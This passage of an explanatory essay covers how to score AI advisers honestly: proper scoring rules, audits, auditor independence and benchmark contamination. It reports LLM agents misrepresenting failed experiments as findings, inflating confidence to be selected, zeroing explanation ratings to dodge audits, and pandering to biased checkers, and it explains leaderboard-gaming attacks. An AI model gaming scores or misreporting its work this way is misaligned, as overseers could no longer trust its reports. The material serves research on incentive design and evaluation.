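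Their proxy was the average forecast m on a question, pushed toward 0 or 1 by the formula

m² / [m² + (1 − m)²].

For example, an average of 0.7 becomes 0.84. Pushing the average away from 0.5 can help because forecasters often hold different evidence. Witkowski and colleagues give the example of a coin that lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely. Someone who has seen one head should forecast 0.68 for the next flip. If two people have each seen a different flip land heads, both should forecast 0.68, but the best forecast from their combined evidence is about 0.76.

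Witkowski and colleagues tested whether the proxy could identify the better of two forecasters. For each of 210 pairs with at least 60 questions in common, they picked a winner using the real outcomes of 30 questions. They then picked a winner on a separate set of up to 30 questions, once with real outcomes and once with the proxy.

With 30 questions, the proxy's winner agreed with the first winner 65% of the time. But the worse forecaster also sometimes wins when scored on 30 real outcomes. After allowing for this, Witkowski and colleagues estimated that the proxy picked the better forecaster 73% of the time, compared with 82% for real outcomes. With four questions or fewer, the proxy picked the better forecaster slightly more often than real outcomes did, presumably because it varies less. When only one real outcome is scored, whoever gave the more extreme forecast in the right direction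 wins.

These are good results for a label available months earlier, but they concern accuracy, not incentives, because the forecasters were not competing to match the proxy. If a principal paid them for matching the group's average forecast, they could earn well by all reporting the same number. Each forecast also influenced the label, but only slightly, since each question had about 58 forecasts. A company that scores one adviser against its own trial avoids both problems.

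### Principals without a signal

Wang and Pfeiffer offer two ways for a principal with no signal of its own to get one from the advisers. In one, the principal gives a single adviser a share of the profit. This adviser wants the principal to choose well, so it has a reason to reveal what it knows. The principal uses that adviser's signal as the label for scoring the other advisers' forecasts. Unlike the recommendation schemes that pay an adviser a share of the result, this method lets the principal combine evidence from several people and still follow a deterministic rule.

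Because the profit-sharing adviser controls the label, it must not take part in the forecasting or collude with anyone who does. It also can't receive its share until the chosen option has produced a result, though the other advisers don't have to wait.

The alternative, known as peer prediction, needs no result. The principal takes two advisers aside and rewards them when their signals agree. Rewarding agreement alone would fail, because both advisers could always say "good". Wang and Pfeiffer therefore use an existing mechanism that penalises blind agreement by drawing on answers to earlier, similar questions.

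A simple version takes the rate at which two advisers' answers match on the same product and subtracts the rate at which they match across different products. Two advisers who always say "good" match every time in both cases, so they earn nothing. Suppose instead that half of all products are good and each adviser honestly reports a signal that is right two times in three. Their answers match 5/9 of the time on the same product and half the time across products, so they earn 1/18 on average.

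Two advisers who both report the opposite of what they see also earn 1/18. Wang calls this a permutation strategy and considers it an inherent limitation of peer prediction that gets worse when several agents learn at once. If the principal treated these reversed reports as true, she would reward the other advisers for predicting the opposite of the truth.

### Conditions on the signal

All of these calculations assume that the signal's errors are independent of the adviser's. Suppose a product starts with even odds of success, and one good signal raises the adviser's estimate to 2/3. The company's trial is also right two times in three overall, but one time in five it repeats the adviser's evidence, perhaps because both drew on the same customers. The adviser's honest forecast of a good trial is then 0.64, compared with 0.56 if the errors were independent. The company, still assuming independence,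 converts 0.64 into a 0.93 chance of success. If the trial then goes well, the company will raise that figure to 0.97, although the evidence supports only 0.76.

An AI adviser could easily share evidence with the trial if the company used the same AI to design the trial or analyse its results. An honest adviser could still cause trouble this way by correctly forecasting what the company asked it to forecast.

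The adviser must also be unable to see the signal. Liu and Chen note that once a forecaster knows the reference answer, repeating it always scores higher than reporting private information. An AI with access to the company's files could look up the trial result, forecast it with certainty and earn a perfect score while telling the company nothing new. The company may be able to notice this, because if its trial is right two times in three, an honest forecast should fall between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecast of 0.95 suggests that the adviser has seen the result, or that the trial is more reliable than the company believes.

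If the company reads the forecasts first and then runs a trial of only the better-rated product, the adviser again influences which result the company sees. An adviser with beliefs of 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B expects an honest forecast to score 0.75 if the company tries A and 0.768 if it tries B. The adviser therefore has an incentive to steer the company towards B, as it does with real launches, though the incentive is smaller here.

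Wang notes that the advisers must trust the principal to pay according to the signal she really received. If an adviser has forecast 0.567 for A and the trial went well, the company owes it 0.81, but would owe only 0.68 if it claimed that the trial went badly. An adviser who expects to be cheated can protect itself by reporting 0.5, which pays 0.75 whichever result the company claims but contains no information.

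This promise is easier to secure than a promise to launch a bad product when a random draw requires it. The company can deposit the trial result with a third party before it asks for advice. A developer that uses the scores only to train or select its own AI saves no money by falsifying them.

Finally, the principal has to know how the signal relates to success for each option. Suppose the trial is right two times in three for A but nine times in ten for B, and the company assumes the lower figure for both. An adviser that gives A a 0.7 chance of success and B a 0.6 chance should forecast favorable trial results with probabilities 0.567 and 0.58. The company converts these to success probabilities of 0.7 and 0.74, and launches the wrong product if it goes by the forecasts. When the trial is equally reliable for both products, a mistake about its reliability distorts the probabilities but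 doesn't change the ranking of the forecasts.

### AI research graded by people who had studied the same question

A principal can privately know the answer to a much larger question than how a trial sale went. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central research questions of two papers that were not yet public, and the researchers who had written those papers graded what the agents produced. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed.

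The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing power for experiments and full web access. The researchers gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 on the scale of a leading machine learning conference, where 1 is a strong reject and 6 a strong accept. The agents handled all the engineering and started from ideas similar to the researchers' own. But they dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments and presented the failures as findings. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

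The researchers who graded the agents' papers had spent months on the same questions, so they could judge the work in far more detail than conference reviewers could. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the researchers' own papers weren't public. The obvious alternative was to submit the agents' papers to a conference anonymously, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that this would produce a noisy label. When two committees at one major conference reviewed the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

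The grades are still quite different from Wang and Pfeiffer's signal. The company's trial result exists before the adviser reports, whereas the researchers decided on a grade after reading the agent's paper, so the writing itself could affect the label. The graders were also coauthors of the evaluation and knew that an AI had written the paper, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they might have favoured their own approach to the question. These concerns would matter more if the grades had been near the acceptance threshold. But the study covers only two papers, both clearly rejected, so it can't show how well such grades separate good work from mediocre work.

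The researchers could match Wang and Pfeiffer's scheme more closely by asking the agent to predict the results of their own unpublished experiments and scoring the predictions with a proper scoring rule. They would have to do this before publishing. One of the two papers has since become public, so an agent with web access could now read it.

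## Scoring against an independent audit

A company with no trial results of its own can have an outside analyst audit the adviser's reports. The analyst can examine the case for B as easily as the case for A, even if the company launches only A. But the company can afford a thorough audit of only some reports, so it must use a cheaper method to score the rest or leave them unscored.

Economists call this problem costly state verification, a term that dates back to Robert Townsend's work in 1979. One party knows something that the other can learn only by paying to check, such as how well a borrower's business did. Della Penna applies the idea to paid advice. The principal randomly chooses which reports get the thorough check and scores the others cheaply. The company still needs a random draw, as it did when it scored only real launches, but an unlucky draw now means paying an analyst instead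 of launching a product that fails.

### When a cheap check is good enough

Suppose the adviser writes a launch plan for A and states whether the plan is ready or needs more work. The company can score that statement with a thorough audit, in which the analyst goes through the plan line by line, or with a quick check, in which a language model reads the plan and gives a verdict within a minute. Either way, the adviser earns one point if its statement matches the verdict and nothing if it doesn't.

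The adviser thinks a thorough audit would find this plan ready with probability 0.35. If the company audits, the adviser expects 0.65 points for honestly saying the plan needs work and 0.35 for claiming it is ready. Della Penna's accounting starts from this 0.3 margin of honesty over lying when the principal uses the better label. Three other quantities can reduce this margin to zero.

The adviser's outside interest is the most it could gain by changing the decision, apart from its score. For example, its developer might earn a fee worth 0.1 points whenever the company launches.

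Label sensitivity, L, is an upper bound on how much the payment can change when the label changes. Here the payment lies between 0 and 1, so L is 1.

Leakage, e, measures how far the label in use differs from the reference label, which here is the thorough audit's verdict. For a yes-or-no verdict, e is the largest gap between the two labels' probabilities of "yes" across all the reports the adviser could write. If the quick check would find this plan ready with probability 0.55, and no report produces a larger gap, then e is 0.2.

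Della Penna proves that honesty remains the adviser's best choice if

margin > outside interest + 2 × L × e.

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, which exceeds the margin of 0.3, so the quick check alone gives no guarantee. The adviser would in fact lie, because it expects 0.45 points for saying the plan needs work and 0.55 for claiming it is ready, plus 0.1 from the launch.

The factor of 2 appears because leakage can change both sides of the adviser's comparison, each by up to L × e. The quick check lowered the honest statement's score by 0.2 points and raised the false one's by 0.2 points.

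The adviser benefits here by copying the quick check's known bias toward "ready", without influencing the check itself. Della Penna calls this pandering to a biased evaluator.

A check that the adviser can influence may do less damage than one with a constant lean. Suppose the quick check agrees with the thorough audit unless the plan claims to be ready, in which case the confident wording raises the chance of a "ready" verdict from 0.35 to 0.55. The honest statement still earns 0.65, and the lie also earns 0.65 once the launch fee is included. The leakage is again 0.2, but it reduces the margin by only half as much as a constant lean would, because the honest score stays the same. A company that protects its scorer against persuasion but ignores a constant lean may therefore leave the larger problem in place.

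The bound is exact for payments like this one, which jump from 0 to 1. Under the Brier score, the gain from lying can be well below the bound. If an event has probability 0.5 but the label is "yes" 70% of the time, an adviser gains only 0.04 by reporting 0.7 instead of 0.5, while the bound allows a gain of 0.4. But the Brier score also penalizes small lies very lightly, so a report that is off by 0.05 loses only 0.0025. If the adviser can report any probability, some lies have a margin close to zero, and with any leakage the guarantee covers only larger lies. The inequality is therefore most useful when the adviser chooses from a few clearly different answers.

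### How many reports to audit

Let a be the chance that the company scores a report by thorough audit. It uses the quick check the rest of the time, so the leakage of the combined label falls to (1 − a) × e. Honesty is then the best choice if

margin > outside interest + 2 × L × (1 − a) × e,

which rearranges to

a > 1 − (margin − outside interest) / (2 × L × e).

With the numbers above, the minimum audit rate is 1 − 0.2/0.4, or one half. The table shows the adviser's expected reward at different audit rates. If the adviser claims the plan is ready, this includes the 0.1 it gets from a launch.

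| Share of reports that get a thorough audit | Honest: "needs work" | False: "ready" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| All | 0.65 | 0.45 |

At exactly 50% the adviser is indifferent, so the company needs to audit slightly more than half of its reports. (Della Penna's version of the formula uses a margin from which he has already subtracted the outside interest, and then subtracts it again. That can call for more audits than necessary.)

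The required audit rate depends heavily on the quality of the quick check. With leakage of 0.1 the company needs no audits, but at 0.4 it must audit more than three quarters of its reports. If the outside interest is as large as the margin, even auditing every report gives no strict incentive for honesty, so the company would have to raise the payments.

Suppose a quick check costs $1 and a thorough audit costs $1,000. If the company audits half of the reports, it spends about $500 per report. Reducing the leakage from 0.2 to 0.15 would lower the required audit rate to one third and save about $167 per report, so a better quick check could be worth much more than $1. If the company never audits, the same improvement gives it no guarantee, because the leakage is still above the 0.1 that the margin allows.

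### Estimating the leakage

The company has to know e to use the formula. Della Penna suggests varying, redacting or replacing the adviser's report while holding the decision and all other evidence fixed, then comparing the resulting labels with the reference. The company could, for example, run the quick check on plans with and without their confident claims and send some of the same plans to the analyst.

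A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty about the average gap between the quick check and the thorough audit. Suppose the company puts one random sample of 100 plans through the quick check and another through the audit, and finds 55 ready in the first and 35 in the second. The 95% interval for the average gap runs from about 0.07 to 0.33. The company needs no audits if the gap is at the lower end of that range, but it needs to audit about 70% of its reports if the gap is at the upper end.

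An adviser could also find wording that the company never tested. Della Penna points out that when labels are complex, tests can establish a lower limit on leakage but not an upper one. For an upper limit, the principal has to rely on how it built the scoring system. One method is differential privacy, a data-protection technique that limits how much any single input can change the probabilities of a system's outputs. If changing the report can multiply the probability of any label by at most exp(d), leakage is at most 1 − exp(−d), or about 0.095 for d = 0.1.

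The usual way to get this guarantee is to add random noise to the labels, which also shrinks the margin for honesty. The guarantee also covers only the difference from the same check run without the adviser's report, so it misses any bias present in both. A quick check that called every plan ready would have zero leakage by this measure, although an adviser could pander to it perfectly. The company still needs some thorough audits to find out which way its quick check is biased and to correct for it.

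### Why the draw must ignore the report

The audit formula assumes that nothing in the report affects its chance of an audit. Suppose the company audits every plan longer than twenty pages and no others, expecting this to cover about half. The adviser can write nineteen pages, claim that the plan is ready and collect the 0.65 from the first row of the table. The company can prevent this by choosing which plans to audit at random, using a seed it committed to in advance or a public source of random numbers.

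The principal also can't simply fine the adviser whenever the quick check and the audit disagree. In the example, the quick check finds the plan ready 55% of the time and the audit 35% of the time, so they must disagree in at least 20% of cases even if the adviser is honest. Della Penna notes that the principal would need repeated pairs of verdicts, or records of how the scoring system reached them, to separate manipulation from chance.

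In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study selective auditing of explanations by large language models (LLMs). A model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. To check a rating, the verifier replaces that part several times and counts how often the answer changes. Every replacement requires another call to the model, so the verifier may want to concentrate on the parts the model rates highest.

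An audit can lower even an honest model's score. Zhang and colleagues penalize each audited rating by the squared difference between the rating and the measured influence. If replacing a part changes the answer half of the time and the verifier tries three replacements, the measurement is noisy enough that a perfectly accurate rating loses 0.083 on average. If the model rates the part at 0, the verifier never checks it and the model loses nothing. The model therefore scores best by claiming that nothing influenced its answer.

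Zhang and colleagues calculated the best ratings for a simulated agent to give on 4,000 cases, which they built from five commercial LLMs' answers to questions in four benchmarks. When audits were proportional to the ratings, the agent rated 63.1% of the parts truthfully and reduced its ratings of the other 36.9% to zero. Adding a bonus for each rated part that the verifier checked made the agent inflate its ratings of 63.1% of the parts.

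The two figures of 63.1% probably match for a reason. The bonus leads the agent to inflate its ratings of parts that had no influence, so about 63% of all parts probably had none, and the truthful rating for those parts is zero. If so, the agent under proportional audits was truthful only about parts with no influence and hid the influence of nearly all the others.

When the chance of an audit did not depend on the ratings, every rating was truthful. Setting aside 10% of the audit budget for such audits, and directing the rest at highly rated parts, restored truthful ratings in about 98% of cases without changing the total number of audits. Two other strictly proper scores gave the same result, so it does not depend on the squared error.

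The 10% share won't suit every task. Zhang and colleagues derive the share above which honest ratings beat a set of zeros. Suppose two of five parts each change the answer two thirds of the time and the other three never do. With three replacements per part, the share must exceed 29% by their formula. Thirty replacements make the measurements less noisy, so honest ratings lose less and a 4% share is enough. The 10% share probably worked well in the simulation because most parts either always changed the answer or never did, which leaves little noise.

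When researchers showed five real LLMs a menu of possible ratings with the expected reward for each, the models almost always chose zeros under proportional audits and the truth under report-independent audits. When the menu left out the rewards, they chose the truthful option much less often. Over repeated rounds with feedback, they moved in the predicted direction, though less sharply. The evidence for the 10% share comes from the simulated agent and the mathematics, since Zhang and colleagues did not test it on real models.

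A principal could let the chance of an audit depend on the report, provided every possible report had some chance of being audited. It would have to score only the audited reports and divide each score by that report's chance of being audited, as with randomly chosen launches.

### Paying only for audited reports

An audit rate of one half may be more than the company can afford. The rate has to be that high because the quick check still determines the payment for all unaudited reports. If the company pays only for audited reports, the quick check's errors no longer affect the adviser's pay, and any positive audit rate preserves the average incentive. With a 10% rate, the company pays ten points when an audit confirms the adviser's statement and nothing otherwise. The adviser again expects 0.65 points for honesty and 0.45 for the lie, including the launch fee.

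As with randomly chosen launches, the disadvantage is that the payments vary more. At a 10% audit rate, the variance of the honest adviser's payment is about 27 times as large as when the company audits everything.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to systems in which several AI agents compete for attention. In one test, six agents each proposed documents in response to a search query, and a coordinator used the documents from the two agents that reported the most confidence. Each selected agent earned one point, which gave the agents an outside interest in the decision.

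The agents exaggerated their confidence when Zhou and colleagues told them they would be rewarded for being selected. Their average confidence was 0.218 higher than when they were asked to restate it with no reward on offer, and 95.8% of the agents that would otherwise have missed the cutoff reported enough confidence to pass it. Adding a Brier score reduced the average exaggeration to 0.070, but 51.6% still passed.

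A proper score alone can't prevent this because selection gives the agent the full reward at once, while the penalty for a lie grows gradually with its size. An agent that overstates its confidence by 0.2 loses 0.04 on the Brier score. If the overstatement gets it selected and earns it a whole point, it gains far more than it loses.

The remedy is to subtract the value of selection from the agent's payment, so that only the Brier score influences its report. The coordinator fixes the chance of an audit before it sees any reports, audits both selected and unselected candidates, and divides the audited scores by that chance. Zhou and colleagues also propose a term that credits a selected agent for useful results and charges it for the value other agents lose because it was selected.

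They tested these payments on LLM agents that could look up the expected payoff of every report they might make. With the plain Brier score, 75.3% of the agents below the cutoff exaggerated enough to pass it. Subtracting the value of selection reduced this to 2.1%, and the additional term reduced it to 0.8%. The additional term helped more in simulations where agents misjudged their payoffs slightly, reducing the share of changes to the selection from 18.6% to 11.2%.

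Under the plain Brier score, more agents cheated with the payoff table than without it. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' models were much better at exploiting an audit rule when they could see the rewards. An LLM may therefore be honest under a flawed scoring rule only because it hasn't found a way to exploit the rule. Training the model on that score could teach it to do so.

The subtraction works only if the coordinator knows what selection is worth. When Zhou and colleagues simulated a 5% error in that value, the simple subtraction produced exactly the right selection for only about 15% of queries, down from 100%, and the version with the additional term did so for 46.5%. An agent just below the cutoff can win selection with a tiny lie, so its incentive to be honest is close to zero and almost any remaining outside interest can outweigh it.

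Rare audits also made payments erratic. At an audit rate of 10%, the variance of payments was 15.4 times as high as with full auditing in the search task, and 30.1 times as high in a second task, where agents diagnosed faults in databases. In more than half the rounds, the coordinator audited nobody. Zhou and colleagues calculated these figures by replaying the same reports with different audit draws, so the figures measure the financial risk of rare audits but not whether LLM agents would stay honest under them.

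### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All of these calculations use the thorough audit as the standard. If the auditor is biased, auditing more reports moves the label closer to the auditor's bias. In the extreme case, the auditor approves every plan, so the adviser earns a full point for claiming that a bad plan is ready, and a higher audit rate raises the adviser's expected score for lying.

An auditor that depends on the audited party for work has a motive to be generous. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year field experiment on this conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to have environmental audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Under that system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although true emissions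 were typically higher.

For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, so a plant could no longer reward a favourable report or replace a strict auditor. Independent agencies repeated a random selection of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors also received a bonus for accuracy. These auditors reported more truthfully and gave far fewer plants false reports of compliance. The plants then reduced their pollution.

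This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives affect the label, because the experiment compared the two arrangements in the same industry and checked the auditors against independent measurements. The lower pollution also suggests that better labels can change the behaviour of those being audited. But the researchers changed several things together, so we can't tell from the overall result how much of the effect came from random assignment, the fee, the repeat measurements or the bonus.

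A company that hires an auditor to check an outside adviser's plan is in a better position than the regulator in Gujarat, because it chooses and pays the auditor itself and loses money if a bad plan passes. The conflict of interest returns if the adviser's developer pays for the audit, or if the company mainly wants a favourable result to show customers or regulators.

Much commercial auditing of AI has this problem. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* interviews professional AI testers, who usually judge whole systems rather than individual reports. Patrick Sullivan, of the compliance firm A-LIGN, says that a "pay-for-play business" will always appear less than impartial, so accreditation bodies should supervise the auditors. Many evaluators also have other commercial ties to the companies whose systems they might assess. Financial auditors have detailed rules against such conflicts,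 but according to Fathom, AI evaluators don't yet even share a definition of independence.

The client first influences an audit by choosing the auditor. Clients find auditors through reputation and personal networks, and Shea Brown, who runs the auditing firm BABL AI, says clients can't tell which firms are able to do the work. The client also decides how much access to give the auditor, which determines what methods the auditor can use.

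Clients often help set the standard as well. Rumman Chowdhury, founder of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says she always works with the client to define what a good result is. She does this because a test of whether an AI system distracts drivers has little in common with a test of an insurance agent, and few ready-made standards exist. But in Della Penna's terms, a marking scheme that the audited party can influence is a source of leakage, even if the evaluator applies it impartially.

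The people Fathom interviewed work for firms that could gain from greater demand for accredited audits, which is a reason to be cautious about the remedies they propose. Their doubts about their own field are more persuasive because they have little to gain from expressing them. Chowdhury says that "being a purely independent evaluator is nearly impossible" at present.

Using an AI as the auditor removes the fee but can make the auditor dependent in a different way. Della Penna cites research showing that LLM judges favour text they recognise as their own. A model can also have the same biases across separate prompts, so if a company uses one model as both adviser and auditor, both may make the same mistakes. He suggests using a different model to evaluate, controlling what information it can see and keeping some tests secret.

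The Gujarat arrangement would be harder to copy for AI agents than for factories. A central body could assign and pay the auditors in the same way, but it would also need to check their work. In Gujarat, a second team could measure a plant's emissions again. Brown says that repeatable tests of AI agents are very difficult because agents can meet so many situations, and that an outside auditor may have to test individual components and judge the whole from those. If two competent auditors can reach different conclusions for good reasons, a repeat audit is a weak test of whether the first auditor was honest.

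## Scoring against a withheld benchmark

The answers in a withheld benchmark exist before the AI reports, so they don't depend on an auditor's opinion of its report. The company in our example knows how forty past launches turned out, so if it asks three AI advisers to forecast them, the label is action-neutral. The company can adopt the adviser with the best score and follow its advice every time, without having to launch the worse product to get honest forecasts.

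The benchmark doesn't score the forecasts for A and B, so an adviser with no stake in the launch has no reason to lie about them but also gets no reward for accuracy.

### Three ways to hide the answers

The forty launches are a private test set for scoring a whole model. The company runs each adviser on every item and uses the average score as a guide to that adviser's future work. It can reuse the same items for many advisers and many later decisions.

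Hidden tests score a single piece of work. Suppose the company asks an AI to write a program that works out how much stock each shop needs. The company prepares twenty sales records with the correct stock levels and runs the finished program on them. If the AI had seen these tests, it could have written a program that stored the twenty answers and failed on everything else. Della Penna's marketplace can use hidden tests to check a computer migration. Unlike the forty launches, hidden tests score the job at hand, so they give the AI's developer a reason to get that job right.

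The company can also mix known-answer items into live work. If an AI sorts 2,000 customer complaints, the company can add 100 that its staff have already sorted. An AI that gets 80% of those right probably gets between 72% and 88% of the others right, as long as the added complaints resemble the rest and the AI can't recognise them. This method tests the AI on current material under normal working conditions, but the company needs a steady supply of new known-answer items.

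### When the answers reach the training data

A benchmark can fail if the AI's training data contained the answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it can happen even if nobody leaks the test. For example, newspapers may have reported how the company's forty products sold, and a language model may have been trained on those reports.

Suppose one adviser correctly predicts 60% of launches whose results were not in its training data, and a rival predicts 65%. If the first adviser's training data included the results of eight of the forty launches, it would get those eight right and 60% of the other 32. Its average score would be 68%, so it would tend to beat the better forecaster. The company could use only launches that finished after the advisers' training data ends, but that might leave very few.

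Researchers can check for contamination by writing new items and seeing whether scores fall. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Their new set, GSM1k, had more than a thousand problems of similar difficulty. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on it, while the leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

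Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro (2025) tests AI agents on software engineering, using public tasks from open-source projects and private tasks from start-ups' code. When it came out, GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 15% of the private ones, and Claude Opus 4.1 solved about 23% and 18%. The models may have done worse on the private tasks because they had trained on the open-source code but not on the start-ups' code, or because the start-ups' code is harder to work with.

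ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, had a similar gap in 2026. ARC Prize, the foundation behind it, tests leading models on unpublished games. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the benchmark but 13.3% on the public games. ARC Prize reports that one contest entrant found that scores on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. Again, the gap may exist only because the public games are easier.

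A scorer can divide one pool of items at random into a public and a private part. The two parts then differ in difficulty only by chance, so a much higher score on the public part suggests that the model has adapted to those items.

### When the scores give the answers away

A benchmark can also wear out when nobody outside ever sees its items, because each published score reveals a little about the answers.

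Suppose a developer submits 1,000 sets of random guesses to a test of 100 yes-or-no questions. Each set gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. About one set in a thousand gets 66 or more, so the best submission will score about 66%, but it would score 50% on new questions.

The company faces the same problem when it compares advisers. If twenty advisers guess at random whether each of the forty launches succeeded, the best will score about 65%. The company could guard against this by retesting the winner on launches it has not yet used.

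A developer can learn much more by combining scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack in which the attacker submits random sets of answers and keeps every set that scores above 50%. The attacker then answers each question the way most of the kept sets did. On the 100-question test, each kept set gets only about 54% right, but combining them cancels out most of their errors. After 1,000 random submissions, the combined answers would get about 97 questions right, although the attacker knows nothing about the subject.

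The same attack would score about 61% on a test of 4,000 questions. Rounding the published scores isn't enough to prevent it, because Blum and Hardt's proof holds even when those scores are off by up to one divided by the square root of the number of questions, which is 1.6 points here.

Normal development can have an effect similar to submitting random guesses, because a developer who keeps every change that raises the score will keep some that helped only on the benchmark's particular items.

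Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, used a common method of building a classifier to show that reusing a holdout can inflate the classifier's score. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random yes-or-no label, so nothing in the data could predict the label. Their simulated analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training data. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, despite a true accuracy of 50%, because the analyst had already used the holdout to choose the measurements.

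### Limiting what each score reveals

Dwork and colleagues' solution, called Thresholdout, gives the analyst free use of the training set but puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout. When the analyst asks how accurate a model is, the algorithm:

1. computes its accuracy on both sets
2. reports the training accuracy if the two figures differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds random noise
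3. otherwise reports the holdout accuracy with some noise added, and subtracts one from a fixed budget
4. stops answering when the budget runs out.

If the threshold is 4 points and we ignore the noise, the algorithm reports 72% for a model that scores 72% in training and 70% on the holdout. The analyst learns only that the two scores are close. If another model scores 85% in training and 70% on the holdout, the algorithm reports about 70% and uses one unit of the budget. The noise in each answer prevents the analyst from working out the holdout labels by comparing many answers.

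When Dwork and colleagues repeated their experiment with Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about 4 points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, where twenty of the measurements did carry information about the label, the analyst could still find a good classifier.

The formal guarantee needs far more data than most AI benchmarks have. To have 95% confidence that 1,000 answers are all within 10 points of the truth, a scorer would need about 1.7 million holdout items by the formulas in the proof, even with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend these values for direct use, and their experiments used less noise than the proof requires.

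Thresholdout also works best when most models do about equally well on the public and hidden items. An AI that has memorised the public items will do much better on them, so nearly every question about it will use up some of the budget.

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards, and it needs no training set. The leaderboard stores each developer's best published score. If a new submission beats that score by more than a fixed step, the leaderboard publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise it shows the old score again. If the step is 2 points and the stored score is 70%, a submission that scores 71.5% still shows as 70%, while one that scores 72.6% shows as 72%.

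With this step, a developer can see at most about fifty improvements, however many submissions it makes, so an attacker has few informative scores to combine. Under attack, an ordinary leaderboard's error can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can make the error ten times as large. Blum and Hardt's upper limit on the Ladder's error grows by only about a quarter over the same range.

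The Ladder also has a version that sets the step automatically, based on how much two submissions disagree. Suppose a new version of an adviser corrects twelve answers on a 100-item test but gets eight wrong that the old version got right. It has gained 4 points, but the step is about 4.5, so its published score doesn't change. The Ladder's main drawback on a small test is that it hides modest improvements even if they are real.

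In simulations with 4,000 leaderboard items, this version resisted the attack, while an ordinary leaderboard greatly overstated the attacker's accuracy. Blum and Hardt also applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. The rankings hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant.

A developer could get around the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten accounts would require about ten times as many items. Blum and Hardt suggest a variant that avoids this problem by keeping one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team.

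### How often competitors overfit

Repeated use of a withheld benchmark often does little harm in practice. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 Kaggle competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle normally splits the test items at random into two parts, publishing scores on one during the contest and using the other for the final ranking. A model that has overfitted to the first part should therefore do worse on the second.

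In most of the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the average gap between the two parts was within 2 points in either direction. Five had larger gaps, but four of those had very small test sets or data from very few people, and the fifth had not split its items randomly. In the four most popular competitions, the gaps were only about 1 point even among the top tenth of submissions.

These competitions are good evidence about normal use because they cover many kinds of data and the entrants had a strong incentive to raise their public scores. One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that if competitors only check whether a new version clearly beats their previous best, they use the scores much as the Ladder would.

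Many of the tests were also very large. The most popular of the accuracy competitions had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test items. Even if every submission had been random guesses at yes-or-no questions, the best would have scored only about 0.4 percentage points above chance. Roelofs and colleagues suggest a minimum of about 10,000 items to protect against overfitting. Difficult AI benchmarks often have a few hundred items or fewer, so the Kaggle results are less reassuring for them. The main protection for these benchmarks is that whoever holds the items can limit how often developers see a score.

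### Who holds the items

ARC Prize keeps two hidden sets of 120 tasks for ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle benchmark it introduced in 2025. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the private set is fully hidden, while the "semi-private" set carries some risk of leakage because ARC Prize has sent it to commercial AI services.

This risk is hard to avoid when testing a commercial model that runs only on its developer's servers, because the scorer has to send the questions there. ARC Prize requires the developers of the models it tests to agree not to retain the data. The tasks remain secret only if the developers keep that agreement and their systems don't store the data by accident.

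In its 2025 contest, ARC Prize used a semi-private set of tasks for the live leaderboard and scored entrants on a private set only once, after the contest closed. Teams also had to publish their solutions before receiving their private scores, so they couldn't use those scores to improve their entries.

OpenAI has much more access than other developers to FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems produced by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems, and can see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. Epoch AI admits that it did not explain this arrangement clearly enough, which led contributors and other researchers to complain.

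Epoch AI replied to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It said its contract had limited what it could disclose, but conceded that it should have insisted on being open with the problem writers. It also said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, and that the holdout set would allow an independent check.

Outsiders cannot verify a verbal agreement not to train on the problems, and a developer that keeps the agreement can still benefit from access to them. Suppose a developer has ten equally good versions of a model, each able to solve half of such problems, and releases the one that does best on 300 problems it can see. If the versions' errors were independent, that version would score about 54% on average. The published score would be too high even though the developer had trained on none of the problems.

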